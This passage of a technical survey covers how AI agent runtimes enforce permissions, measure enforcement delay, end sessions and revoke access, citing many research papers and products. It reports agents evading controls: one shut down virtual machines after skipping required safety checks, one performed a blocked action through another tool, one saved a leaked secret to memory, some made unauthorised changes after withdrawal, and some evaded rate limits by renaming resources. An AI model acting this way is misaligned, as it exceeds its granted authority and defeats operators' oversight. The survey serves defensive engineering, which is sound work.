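The tools still have to log in to services such as GitHub. A network allowlist doesn't protect their credentials well, because a thief would probably use a stolen GitHub token at GitHub, which the agent has to be able to reach. Microsoft's solution gives each tool a meaningless placeholder instead. When the agent pushes code to a repository, the proxy checks the placeholder and replaces it with a real, short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so an agent that copied one couldn't use it to push to another repository.

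This doesn't help with secrets that arrive as ordinary data. In a third incident, the agent found a password or key that someone had left in a customer's repository. It quoted the secret in its report and saved it to its long-term memory with a note never to use it. Reading the repository was part of the job, so there was no reason to block it at any enforcement point. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it.

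The fourth incident was the most serious. The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in its memory. Its permissions allowed the shutdown, and the approval policy didn't cover the route it used.

A restriction at the remote service could have stopped this. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes how customers can give the agent's account either read-only or broader rights. With read-only rights, Azure would refuse the shutdown, whichever tool the agent used. The agent would then need a user's approval, and the approved action would run with that user's rights.

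Mehta and Agarwal write that every change to a production system currently needs human approval and that deletions are blocked. They want to let low-risk changes proceed without approval and are building a separate guard to classify changes by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. They also report that Microsoft recently closed two gaps. One let the agent perform a blocked action through a different tool, and the other let an MCP server expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it.

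This is a company's description of its own product, and it doesn't include the rate of such incidents before or after the redesign. Parts of the product documentation also differ from it. Microsoft's network settings have three modes, and the default is "Unrestricted", which Microsoft recommends only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data. Customers can instead route traffic through their own virtual network, but this covers only traffic from the sandbox. The agent's built-in Azure tools run outside it, and their traffic takes a different route. A customer who wants undeclared connections blocked therefore has to change the default mode and check separately what the built-in tools can reach.

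## How much delay does enforcement add?

Published figures for this delay range from about a microsecond to several seconds, mostly because they measure different things. Four kinds of delay can occur in the running example:

- **Start-up:** the runtime builds the test writer's sandbox before the sub-agent can do anything.
- **Decision:** the enforcement point compares an access with the manifest before it lets the access through.
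- **Containment:** the sub-agent has got past a check, and some time passes before monitoring software notices and stops it.
- **Waiting:** a person or a second model has to judge a request that the rules don't settle.

Start-up, decisions and waiting only make the task take longer, because the agent can't carry out the action until they are over. Slow containment allows more harm, because the agent or a program it started is still running after a violation and can copy more files or send more data.

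A person's slow response can delay an agent's work or prolong the risk when something goes wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording approval latency for agents that need a person's approval. For more independent agents that hand over to a person when something goes wrong, it proposes recording the time until the person acknowledges the problem, the time until they have competent control, and what the agent did in the meantime.

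### Starting a sandbox

Bühler and colleagues timed the start-up of five of the malicious or vulnerable servers from their security tests, with and without AgentBound's container. On average over five runs, the container added 89 to 321 milliseconds (ms) on a MacBook Pro and 181 to 433 ms on a Debian Linux virtual machine. A server normally starts once per session, so few users would notice the delay.

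Start-up time matters more if the runtime builds a new sandbox for every command. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that restricts an ordinary Linux process and needs no container image. The paper reports a start-up time of about 6 ms, compared with 30 ms for bubblewrap and similar tools, 100 ms for Firecracker's small virtual machines and 300 ms for Docker without administrator rights. For 400 commands, start-up would take 2.4 seconds in total with Sandlock and two minutes with Docker. However, Sandlock's processes share the host's kernel, and it is not designed to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws.

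Downloads can take much longer than any of this. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image was not yet on the machine and loaded three large Python packages. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. A sandbox restored from a saved copy of its memory, with one package already loaded, was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Most of the 17.4 seconds shouldn't really be counted as delay from enforcement, since an unrestricted agent on a new machine would need the same packages.

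An operator who prepares the image in advance can't always predict which packages an agent will need. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. The test writer has no network access, so a missing package would stop it altogether.

### What AgentBound's 0.6 milliseconds includes

Bühler and colleagues report that, once a server is running, AgentBound adds an average of 0.6 ms on a MacBook (M3 Pro processor, 36 GB of memory) and 0.29 ms on a Debian machine (16 cores, 32 GB). They timed four operations inside and outside the container: reading an environment variable, reading a file, writing a file and fetching text from a web address. They ran each operation 1,000 times on each machine.

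The paper's introduction attributes the 0.6 ms to the malicious servers, but the paper later describes the experiment as a simulated session made up of the four operations. Neither average includes the time for container start-up, package downloads or the user's answers to the consent prompts, which come before AgentBound launches a server.

AgentBound sets the container's limits beforehand, so it never pauses a tool call to check it against the manifest. The 0.6 ms is therefore the delay from working inside the container. The experiment did not time a refusal. The time for a web fetch can easily vary by more than 0.6 ms between attempts, so a difference this small is little evidence of how enforcement affects fetches.

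### Why the other figures don't compare

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) measures the decision time of a proxy that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules. *ActPlane* (2026) reports the time for single operations, such as opening a file, under rules that run inside the Linux kernel and cover every program an agent starts. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) times a check that searches content for confidential data, both in a test program and in a real product, FIA Workbench. For healthcare agents, *Caging the Agents* (2026) estimates the network delay from gVisor, which puts a second kernel between a container and the host.

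| System | What the time covers | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | One operation, inside versus outside the container | 0.6 ms and 0.29 ms added (means) | MacBook and Debian machine, 1,000 runs |
| AgentWall | Decision on one tool call | 0.198 ms (mean), 0.745 ms (95th percentile) | macOS, 14 calls |
| ActPlane | Opening one file with 100 rules loaded | 0.0134 ms, against 0.0006 ms without rules (medians) | 24-core Intel desktop, seven trials |
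| Test program | One content check | 0.005–0.007 ms (medians) | Everything in memory |
| FIA Workbench | One content check | 3.68 ms (median) | Real product, 130 checks |
| gVisor | Opening one network connection | about 2–5 ms added | Containers in a cluster |

ActPlane seems far faster than AgentBound, but its delay can add up because a single tool call can open thousands of files. Assuming one run of pytest opens 5,000 files, ActPlane with 100 rules would add about 64 ms. ActPlane's tests measured only permitted operations, so they don't include the delay from a refusal.

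AgentWall's 95th percentile is the slowest of its 14 calls, which was also the first on the list. In another call, AgentWall took 0.271 ms to decide that a command to install software needed a person's approval, not including the wait for that approval.

The content check took more than 500 times as long in the product as in the test program. Saving an audit record took more than 100 times as long, with a median of 6.34 ms over 20 writes, because the product wrote to a database. Figures from a prototype that keeps everything in memory may therefore understate the delay in a deployment.

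Some of the results are mean delays and others are medians. An operator estimating the total delay over many calls needs the mean, because a few very slow calls can make up most of the total without changing the median.

Timing whole tasks avoids most of these problems. In *ActPlane*, 32 rules added 1.9% to the time taken to replay 68 recorded agent actions and 6.5% to the time taken to build the Linux kernel, which involves constantly opening files and starting programs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that its rule checks changed the mean running time of simulated customer-service tasks by less than 7%. With a faster model, the same checks would take up a larger share of the total time.

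### When a model or a person decides

Checking a tool call with a second model takes much longer than checking it against written rules. In *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), checks on a local tool call take less than 1 ms, including about 0.09 ms to verify a signature, on a machine with 8 cores and 16 GB of memory. A check that uses a model adds 150 to 500 ms.

*SARC* (2026), a proposal for building rules into agent systems, argues that a check should take no longer than the tool call it controls and should never need a model call. A model call would roughly double the time for each step and introduce the same unpredictability the check is supposed to limit.

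Enforcement can be made faster by limiting calls to a model. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), unrelated to NVIDIA's Sentry, describes a system that settles most actions with fast checks and consults a model on 3.1% of them. Each consultation takes 1.2 seconds on two large graphics processors, but the average over a whole run is 0.073 seconds. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a system that makes one model call per run to translate written instructions into formal rules. The whole process averages 4.38 seconds, and the model call accounts for 92.5% of that. Both designs weaken SARC's objection about time. Its objection about unpredictability still applies wherever a model makes the final decision, but a manifest's path and host rules don't need a model.

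Waiting for a person's approval takes longer still. Of the categories of protection surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), only runtime approval pauses the agent for a human decision. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports human intervention times of 23.9 and 13.8 seconds, but those people were already working alongside the agent, and someone in a meeting might take an hour.

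### How much can happen before containment?

ActPlane's rules can block an operation before it happens, so a blocked write never reaches the disk. They can also kill the program after the operation, which stops it from trying another route but doesn't undo the operation. In one test, ActPlane took a median of 0.176 ms to register a forbidden program start, including the time to launch the program.

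Even a very short delay can be too long for a small file. Suppose the test writer reaches an outside server over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and /work/billing/api.yaml is 20 kilobytes (both assumed). Sending the file takes about 0.16 ms, so containment that takes 10 ms is too late. In the same 10 ms, a thief copying a 50-gigabyte customer database would get only about 1.25 megabytes. Fast containment therefore protects large datasets much better than it protects passwords and keys, which need a check before access.

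### NVIDIA Sentry

In September 2026, NVIDIA announced Sentry, an optional hardware layer for OpenShell. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic), while the agent runs on the server's main processor. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) presents this separation as protection that still works when the server's own software can't be trusted. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* notes that Sentry requires supported hardware, which rules out an ordinary developer's laptop.

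BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the language model. A proxy called DOCA Tower inspects traffic in both directions. Another component, DOCA Argus, reads the memory of the container or virtual machine the agent runs in, so Sentry doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it is doing. According to NVIDIA's summary of the post, which is labelled as AI-generated, the proxy also decrypts traffic and checks requests against written rules, and specialised models classify messages either before the proxy forwards them or separately from the traffic.

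Sentry can therefore cause two of the four delays. If the proxy holds a request until a rule allows it, the wait is a decision delay, and a refused request does no harm however long the check takes. If Argus finds an altered program in memory, or a model classifies a message that the proxy has already forwarded, the violation has already happened and the remaining time is exposure. If a mistake in the file rules let the test writer read the billing file from the local disk, the proxy would have nothing to inspect until the agent's software sent the contents to the model.

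NVIDIA claims that Sentry contains threats "in milliseconds", but no measurement behind the claim appears to be public. Infosecurity Magazine and Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* both attribute the figure to NVIDIA and cite no test. The summary of NVIDIA's launch post, *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026), also describes enforcement "at line speed", but that refers to how much traffic the hardware can handle, not how soon it reacts. In other product material, NVIDIA claims threat detection up to 1,000 times faster than some software methods, which would at best cut a ten-minute detection to 0.6 seconds.

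It is also unclear when the clock starts. The time during which harm can occur is

exposure = time to notice + time to decide + time to cut off.

Gulf News applies the millisecond figure to an agent's attempt to cross its software boundary, which would cover the whole delay. NVIDIA's summary applies it to enforcement in the hardware, which might cover only the final cut-off. If, for example, a model took 150 ms to classify a message and the hardware then cut the agent off in 2 ms, "within milliseconds" would be true of the cut-off, but the exposure would last at least 152 ms.

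Containment time can only be measured for violations that Sentry detects. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* calls it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted activity, and notes that this also depends on how the operator configures the rules. A convincing test would report how many violations Sentry missed, along with the median and 99th-percentile times from the forbidden action to the cut-off.

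### A delay budget for 400 tool calls

Suppose the two agents repairing the failing test make 400 tool calls, one after another.

| Source of delay | Calculation | Total | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working inside AgentBound's container | 400 × 0.6 ms | 0.24 seconds | Measured average on a MacBook |
| Check with an online policy server | 400 × 50 ms | 20 seconds | Assumed |
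| Second model for 3.1% of calls | 12.4 × 1.2 seconds | about 15 seconds | Agent-Sentry's measurements, from different tasks |
| Second model for every call | 400 × 1.2 seconds | 8 minutes | The same 1.2 seconds |
| One human approval | 1 × 90 seconds | 90 seconds | Assumed |

The single approval takes more than four times as long as all 400 container overheads and online checks together, so avoiding one unnecessary approval would save more time than removing all the overheads and checks. Caching the policy server's answers would reduce the 20 seconds, but agents might then keep using access after somebody has withdrawn it.

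The agent's own model probably takes longer than any of these. *ActPlane* puts one model turn at 2 to 10 seconds. At an assumed 5 seconds, 400 turns take about 33 minutes. The online checks would be 1% of that, and the container overhead about 0.01%. Most operators could accept that much added delay. In the *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) survey, the most common limit on an agent's total response time was in minutes, and 17% of respondents' systems had no limit yet. But developers of voice agents named delay as their biggest challenge, and an extra second from another model is noticeable in a conversation.

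Waiting for approval can also use up an agent's allotted time. Unless the runtime pauses the clock, a 90-second wait uses 7.5% of the test writer's 20 minutes. An approval that arrives after 18:00 has no effect, because the manifest has expired.

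## What does ending a session stop, and what continues?

Suppose the test-writing sub-agent makes six attempts to open /work/billing/api.yaml in two minutes, each by a different route. The runtime refuses all six, so no billing data leaks, but the operator may not want the sub-agent to keep trying. Refusing the call is only the mildest response available. The others stop more, and most of them lose more work:

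| Response | What it stops | What it loses | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | One access | One step, which the agent may be able to replace | The request was outside the manifest, and nothing else looks wrong |
| Pause for review | The agent, until a person decides | Time | The action may be legitimate, but nobody could undo it |
| Withdraw one grant | Every use of one capability | Work that depends on it | A token has leaked, or the resource's owner no longer agrees |
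| End the sub-agent | One agent and anything it started | Its context and unfinished work | It has read malicious text or is stuck in a loop |
| End the session | Both agents and everything they started | All context and unfinished work | An attacker may be steering the parent, or nobody can tell which agent is at fault |

Cutting an agent off in hardware, as NVIDIA's Sentry does, belongs in the last row. A broader response isn't always better. Ending the session over one mistaken path can lose an hour of work, and the agent will probably make the same mistake in a new session with the same manifest.

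A pause may stop less than the operator expects. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop functions of six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five can wait for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, an action that ran in parallel with the approval step went ahead during the pause, so rejecting it afterwards had no effect. In tests with four live models and three tasks chosen to provoke the problem, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs.

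The rate in everyday use is probably much lower, because the models mostly made consequential calls one at a time in an independent set of customer-service tasks. The position of the approval step also matters. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on the LangGraph framework, all 577 actions that ran alongside the approval step took effect during the pause, but none of the 363 actions placed after it did. Developers can therefore avoid the problem by placing the approval step directly before the action it controls.

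### Ending a session step by step

To end the session of the two agents repairing the failing test, the runtime has to do the following:

1. The enforcement point marks the session as ended and refuses every new tool call, model request and sub-agent. The runtime also closes open approval prompts, so that nobody approves an action for a session that has ended.
2. The runtime withdraws the session's credentials, here the package token, and stops renewing them.
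3. It stops the main agent's processes and anything they started.
4. It stops the test writer too, including pytest and any other sub-agents.
5. It asks outside services what happened to requests that have had no reply.
6. It saves the logs, then deletes temporary files and any copies of credentials.

The runtime has to block new calls first, because an agent could otherwise start another process while the runtime was stopping the old ones. Withdrawing credentials early helps because any process the runtime misses can no longer use them to log in. The clean-up shouldn't delete the agents' work without a review, but nobody should trust that work either. The new tests are still in /work/shop/tests, and a hijacked sub-agent may have written malicious ones.

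*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which sets out design decisions for the software around an agent's model, lists similar conditions for a reliable stop. Its tests covered three of them: no tool or model request starts after the stop, open approval requests close, and helper agents stop and report who stopped them. The tests did not cover two other conditions, that the model later receives only true information about the stop and that the program runs its session-end hooks before it exits.

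In one fault it reports, a stop closed an approval prompt, and the model received the message "denied, do not retry". If someone resumed that session, the agent might avoid an action nobody had refused. In another, the program stopped correctly but crashed on exit and skipped the session-end hooks, where an operator might have put the clean-up. One stop test also failed once in ten grouped runs for no known reason, so a single pass is weak evidence that a stop function works.

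### Why a sub-agent can outlive its parent

Ending the main agent doesn't necessarily end the test writer. On Unix, a process normally keeps running after the process that started it exits. If the test writer has its own process, model loop and access token, it may need nothing from the main agent until it tries to return its result.

The runtime therefore needs its own record of which agent started which. It can also put both agents in one container or Linux control group, a set of processes that the kernel can stop together. Stopping the container or group also stops processes missing from the record, including any that pytest started in the background.

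Neither method reaches a sub-agent on another company's servers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation can act unilaterally across a system only if it governs every agent in it. Otherwise, it can withdraw its own credentials and ask the other company to stop the sub-agent. MCP and A2A (a protocol through which agents exchange tasks) both have a cancellation request, but a positive reply doesn't prove that the work has ended.

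Stopping a run can fail even inside one program. Khan cancelled runs while a tool was working on a separate thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. In all five Python frameworks, the caller learned that the run had been cancelled, but the tool's action still took effect. The JavaScript framework had the same problem without a separate thread. Deadlines were also unreliable, and CrewAI, for example, kept the caller waiting past the deadline while the action went ahead.

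However, tools can be built to respond to a stop. Khan ran the same test on Temporal, a system for long-running jobs that delivers a cancellation to a task only when the task checks in. A tool that checked in regularly received the cancellation and did nothing further, while the same tool without check-ins carried out its action. Developers can therefore make a stop much more effective by having their tools check for cancellation just before any irreversible step.

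### Emails, queued jobs and other work already sent

Once a mail server has accepted an email, it can deliver it without the agent. Stopping the agent or withdrawing its token therefore prevents only later emails. A queued job can also run after the agent stops, because the queue keeps the job in its own database and a separate worker program may run it an hour later with the worker's credentials.

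The runtime can sometimes cancel the job through the queue's own interface, but for the email a person may have to send a correction. If a service's reply never arrived, the runtime should record the outcome as unknown instead of retrying the action. A service can detect a repeated request if each action has a stable identifier, but without one a retry might charge a customer twice. Resuming a paused session can also repeat an action. Khan found that in both versions of LangGraph, an action placed before an approval step ran a second time when the session resumed.

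An agent's work can continue after the cancellation has succeeded, the token has stopped working and the process has exited, even though an operator might reasonably believe that the session has ended. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service before it was shut down. A remote worker can still read the message and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

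Their goal is "root-scoped quiescence". A root is an original authorisation, such as a user's permission for one task. It is quiescent when it can't lead to any further protected action and somebody has accounted for everything that services accepted earlier. Other authorisations can stay active. Zhu and Wang propose to reach this state in three stages:

- A central ledger retires the authorisation, so that nobody can issue new rights under it. They call this the cut.
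- Each service that carries out protected actions installs a fence, after which it refuses any action that depends on the retired authorisation.
- The services report what they accepted before their fences, and a coordinator matches every message sent between services with a record of its acceptance, rejection or expiry.

The result is "quiescent" if all work is known to have stopped, "not quiescent" if some work is known to be active, or "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. A timeout never counts as success. Any runtime could adopt this distinction with little effort, and it would help because an operator who sees "no answer from the queue" will keep looking, whereas one who sees "session ended" probably won't.

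Zhu and Wang tested the design on 17 cases, and all produced the results they had specified. An action scheduled before the shutdown still took effect in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fences. With a cut and a fence, the service refused the action in all four cases, including one after a restart and one with a process holding outdated information. The tests ran in a local simulation with no outside providers, so they support the logic of the fence but don't show that existing mail or queue services could install one. If a service had no way to block or query old work, the result would be indeterminate.

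### Checking authority when the action happens

Late actions are easier to prevent if something checks the session's status just before each action. Khan built SoundGate, which does this from outside the agent framework. A tool must get release from the gate before it acts, and after a cancellation the gate refuses every request from that run, including any from a leftover thread. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate, no action got through during a pause. The gate added about 1 ms per write.

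This works only if every consequential action goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, that tool can bypass it. Khan's remedy is a kernel rule that lets tools contact only the gate, so an unconnected tool fails visibly the first time it tries to reach the network. Actions through shared files or other local channels need separate restrictions.

A withdrawal could still arrive after the gate has released an action but before the service carries it out. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes that the service check the approval and make the change in one indivisible operation, so that a withdrawal comes either before both or after both. Santos-Grueiro also built CommitGate, a program that selects a complete and current approval before the service makes its own check. In operations that took 47 to 57 ms in total, CommitGate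 added less than 1 ms on average compared with a direct authorisation check. This figure excludes the time the direct check itself takes.

The approval and the resource often belong to different services, though, so one operation can't cover both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permission from the approval service that works once, for one exact action. It stays valid until it expires, even if somebody withdraws the original approval. If a reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each service's clock is within *ε* seconds of the correct time, the action can happen at most *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. For example, a two-second reservation with clocks accurate to 0.1 seconds can be used up to 2.2 seconds after it is issued.

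An agent that learns of a withdrawal might simply stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with instructions that allowed a change only while the approval, and the conditions for it, still held. Partway through each task, either the approval or one of those conditions changed. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task with an unauthorised change because the service didn't check:

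| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are smaller because its provider refused to answer in some runs. Without a notice, the agents could not discover some of the changes, so the first column overstates their carelessness. But even counting only the 14 changes that their ordinary tools could reveal, GPT-5.6 Sol made 8 unauthorised changes and Gemma made 13. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol most because that model used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, much more often than the others did. Notifying an agent saves wasted work, but the service still has to check.

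An agent that loses one grant can also still do useful work under another. In a coding test, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. When the service checked only that the code hadn't changed, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models still published in all 12 runs. When the service also checked the approval, it blocked all 12 attempts. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a test environment instead. Its instructions named this as the fallback, and a separate grant allowed it.

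### When a withdrawal doesn't reach every gateway

A large system may have many gateways between agents and tools, each with its own copy of who may do what. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a withdrawal into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the withdrawal |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice |
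| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has started to enforce it |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set observation period |

Many systems could plausibly report success at C2 or C3. To test what might happen next, Liu, Yu and Zhang split eight gateways evenly between two receivers. They let both receivers acknowledge and store a withdrawal, then blocked one receiver's connection to its four gateways. Those gateways received 112 of the 225 calls and allowed them all, and all 112 took effect. The result was the same in 30 repetitions on each of two sets of 16 servers. With normal delivery, no calls took effect.

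The 112 calls, or 49.78%, reflect how the researchers divided the calls between gateways, so they aren't an estimate of how often withdrawals fail in practice. But the experiment shows that a stored withdrawal may have no effect on half of a system.

They also ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini on ten tasks and withdrew its access after its first tool call. When every gateway enforced the withdrawal, the agent made 31 further calls across all runs, and the gateways denied them all. With the fault, the gateways allowed 344 calls, and 145 changes took effect. The agent presumably made fewer calls in the first case because it gave up after a few denials.

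A runtime should therefore wait for confirmation from every gateway before it reports that a session has ended. Even then, the report can be premature, for example if an action takes effect despite the confirmation. In an audit of eight cases, treating C4 as completion produced five false reports of success, while the full check produced none. The full check covers only the gateways on its list and the chosen observation period, so it can't rule out a forgotten gateway.

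### A sub-agent with two parents

Suppose the main agent and a separate documentation agent use the same schema-checking sub-agent. If the main agent's session ends and the runtime stops everything below it, the documentation agent loses a sub-agent it is still permitted to use. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes a way to avoid this by withdrawing a particular delegation instead of a whole branch.

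VERA treats delegations as arrows in a graph *G* that starts from trusted roots, such as users. Let reach(*G*) be all the agents that some path of valid delegations connects to a root. Withdrawing a delegation *e* should end the authority of

*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

which means the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. The schema checker keeps its authority because the path through the documentation agent remains.

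A company's runtime can also make the opposite mistake and stop only the agents in its own records. If the main agent's sub-agent has passed work to another company's agent, that agent may keep running even though its only delegation path is gone. If somebody withdraws both parents' delegations to the schema checker, the program must remove both from the graph before it looks for remaining paths. If it checks each withdrawal separately, it finds the path through the other parent each time and stops nothing.

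Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each on LangGraph. Sub-agents with more than one parent appeared in 13 of the 25. VERA kept the shared agent running in all 320 cases where it still had a valid parent but stopping the whole branch would have ended it. The results suggest that shared sub-agents are common enough to plan for, although the combinations aren't a survey of deployed systems.

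The formula assumes that permission from any one parent is enough. If a policy requires both parents to agree, withdrawing either delegation should end the sub-agent's authority. *VERA* also doesn't cover how withdrawals are delivered, so a correct list of agents to stop could still fail to reach a gateway. The schema checker may keep running, but its jobs for the ended session should stop. Zhu and Wang let such a job continue only if another current authorisation independently covers the same work and the system records the switch to that authorisation.

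### Tokens checked offline and online

A service can check an offline token using only the signature, limits and expiry time in the token. This is fast and works when the issuer is unavailable, but the service can't tell from the token whether it has been withdrawn. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), withdrawing a token that services check only offline is extremely hard or even impossible. Services can instead check the token's status online, which adds a network request.

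Suppose an agent makes two calls a second with an offline token that lasts five minutes, and the operator withdraws the token just after issuing it. The agent can still make up to

2 calls per second × 300 seconds = 600 calls.

If withdrawals come at random points in the token's life, the average is 300. Five sub-agents with separate tokens and the same call rate could make up to 3,000 calls between them. Shorter lifetimes reduce the exposure but require more renewals:

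| Method | Most calls after withdrawal | Requests to the issuer per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute token | 600 | 12 |
| One-minute token | 120 | 60 |
| Ten-second token | 20 | 360 |
| Online check for every call | Only calls that have already passed the check | 7,200 |

These figures assume that the issuer refuses to renew a withdrawn token and that all clocks agree. If a gateway stores the answer to an online check for ten seconds, it can allow as many late calls as a ten-second token would. An operator can also make grants expire at the end of each task phase, so fewer remain to withdraw.

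Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay from an online check is usually acceptable, because most services have network access anyway. They also describe an emergency stop for a chain of delegated tokens, in which the user withdraws the first grant and services refuse every token that depends on it. This requires each service to check the whole chain online. Their paper is a proposal, and they did not measure the delay.

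The choice between an offline token and an online check can depend on the action. A five-minute offline token is reasonable for reading public documentation, because six hundred extra reads would do little harm. But a single payment made after access is withdrawn might be expensive enough to justify an online check before every payment. The operator also has to decide what happens when the status service is down. Refusing every call could stop all the agents at once, while allowing every call would let an attacker restore withdrawn access by blocking the service.

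### When should repeated denials end a session?

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system, ACP, that judges each request partly by the agent's recent behaviour. ACP gives a request a base risk score, then adds 20 points if the agent has made more than ten requests in a minute and 15 if it has made the same kind of request at least three times in five minutes. Enough denials in the past day add another 15. ACP approves requests that score up to 39, sends those with higher scores to a person and denies those with the highest, such as 70. After three denials, ACP refuses all requests from that agent during a cooldown period.

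In one experiment, an agent made 500 identical requests for a financial transfer, each with a base score of 35. A version without memory of earlier requests approved all 500. ACP approved 2, sent 8 to a person, denied 3 and refused the remaining 487 during the cooldown. Fernandez gave every request the same timestamp, so earlier requests never became old enough to drop out of the count. The experiment shows that the rules work as designed on extreme repetition, but it doesn't test how they would treat an ordinary agent that has good reasons to repeat a request.

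In another experiment, ACP wrongly denied a request. An agent read public data 11 times, which ACP approved each time, and then requested one sensitive transfer. With no earlier activity, the transfer scored 50 and ACP sent it to a person. After the unrelated reads, it scored 70 and ACP denied it. Fernandez fixed this in the next version by counting requests separately for each combination of agent, capability and resource. ACP then sent the transfer to a person again, but 11 repeated requests within one combination still led to a denial.

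But the cooldown still applies to the whole agent. If the test writer were denied the billing file three times, the cooldown would also stop it from writing tests, which is its job. Fernandez recommends limiting cooldowns to the relevant context as well.

Narrow counts are easier to evade. In an earlier experiment, an agent changed the resource's name slightly in each of ten requests, and ACP sent all ten to a person without denying any or starting a cooldown. An attacker can also start more agents, because each gets its own count. In a test with identical requests on a shared resource, every agent received two approvals before ACP intervened, so five sub-agents would get ten in total. A runtime could count across the whole session instead, but then one sub-agent's harmless activity could again cause a denial for another.

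A fixed number of denials is therefore a poor reason to end a session. Denials can come from a missing permission, an agent stuck in a loop or an attacker, and usually only an attacker calls for ending anything quickly. The resource requested and the route tried are better evidence than the number of denials. One attempt to edit the policy file or use another agent's token could justify ending the sub-agent at once. Trying six different routes to the billing file also justifies ending it, but the main agent can continue unless the log shows that it suggested them. If the sub-agent requests /work/common/schema.json six times in the same way, the manifest is probably missing a file the task needs, and the runtime should pause the sub-agent and request access from somebody who can grant it.

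## How can a running task get access that was not declared?

The test writer is missing two files. Its parent can share schema.json, but only the team that owns the billing files can release api.yaml.

### The schema file and the billing file

The main agent can settle the request for the schema file without involving a person:

1. The test writer tries to read /work/common/schema.json. The enforcement point refuses, and its message explains that the manifest doesn't list the file and that the parent may be able to share it.
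2. The test writer sends its parent the exact path, the operation and its reason.
3. If the main agent agrees that the tests need the schema, it asks the runtime for a new version of the test writer's manifest with one extra line, permission to read that file.
4. The runtime compares the new version with the main agent's current grant. The file is inside /work/common, so the attenuation rule holds.
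5. The runtime puts the new version into force, and the test writer tries again.
6. Once the test writer has finished the tests that use the schema, the runtime removes the line.

A request for all of /work/common would also pass step 4, so the rule doesn't keep the added access small. Either the main agent has to request only one file, or the runtime has to enforce that limit.

In some arrangements, a person has to approve the change. If the operator signed the test writer's manifest as a fixed limit, the operator has to sign the new version too. If another team owns /work/common and has set a lower ceiling for sub-agents, that team has to agree. In OpenShell, step 5 would also require building a new sandbox.

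The billing file takes longer:

1. The enforcement point refuses the read, and the test writer asks its parent.
2. The main agent can't help, because the runtime would reject any manifest that gave the test writer a file its parent can't read.
3. The runtime sends a request to the billing team. It takes the agent's identity, the user's task, the path and the operation from its own records, and labels the stated reason as the agent's words.
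4. The test writer works on tests that don't need the file, or the runtime pauses it and stops its clock.
5. The billing team refuses, approves or offers a substitute, such as a copy of the file without internal addresses.
6. If the team approves, the runtime issues a separate grant to read this one file until, say, 17:30.
7. The runtime withdraws the grant at 17:30, or earlier if the tests are finished.

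Step 6 doesn't specify which agent receives the grant. If the main agent receives it and passes it on, both agents can read the file, although only one needs to. If the test writer receives it directly, it holds a right that its parent, the main agent, lacks, and L3M's proof about the whole tree doesn't cover that case. The direct grant still seems better, as long as the runtime records the billing team as the source of that right.

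Withdrawing a grant to a file prevents the agent from opening the file again, for example to read a later version. It doesn't remove contents that are already in the agent's context.

### Starting again with a new manifest

The simplest way to widen access is to end the session, add a line to the manifest and start again. The runtime then doesn't have to support permission changes during a run, and the operator decides on the access before the new agent has read anything.

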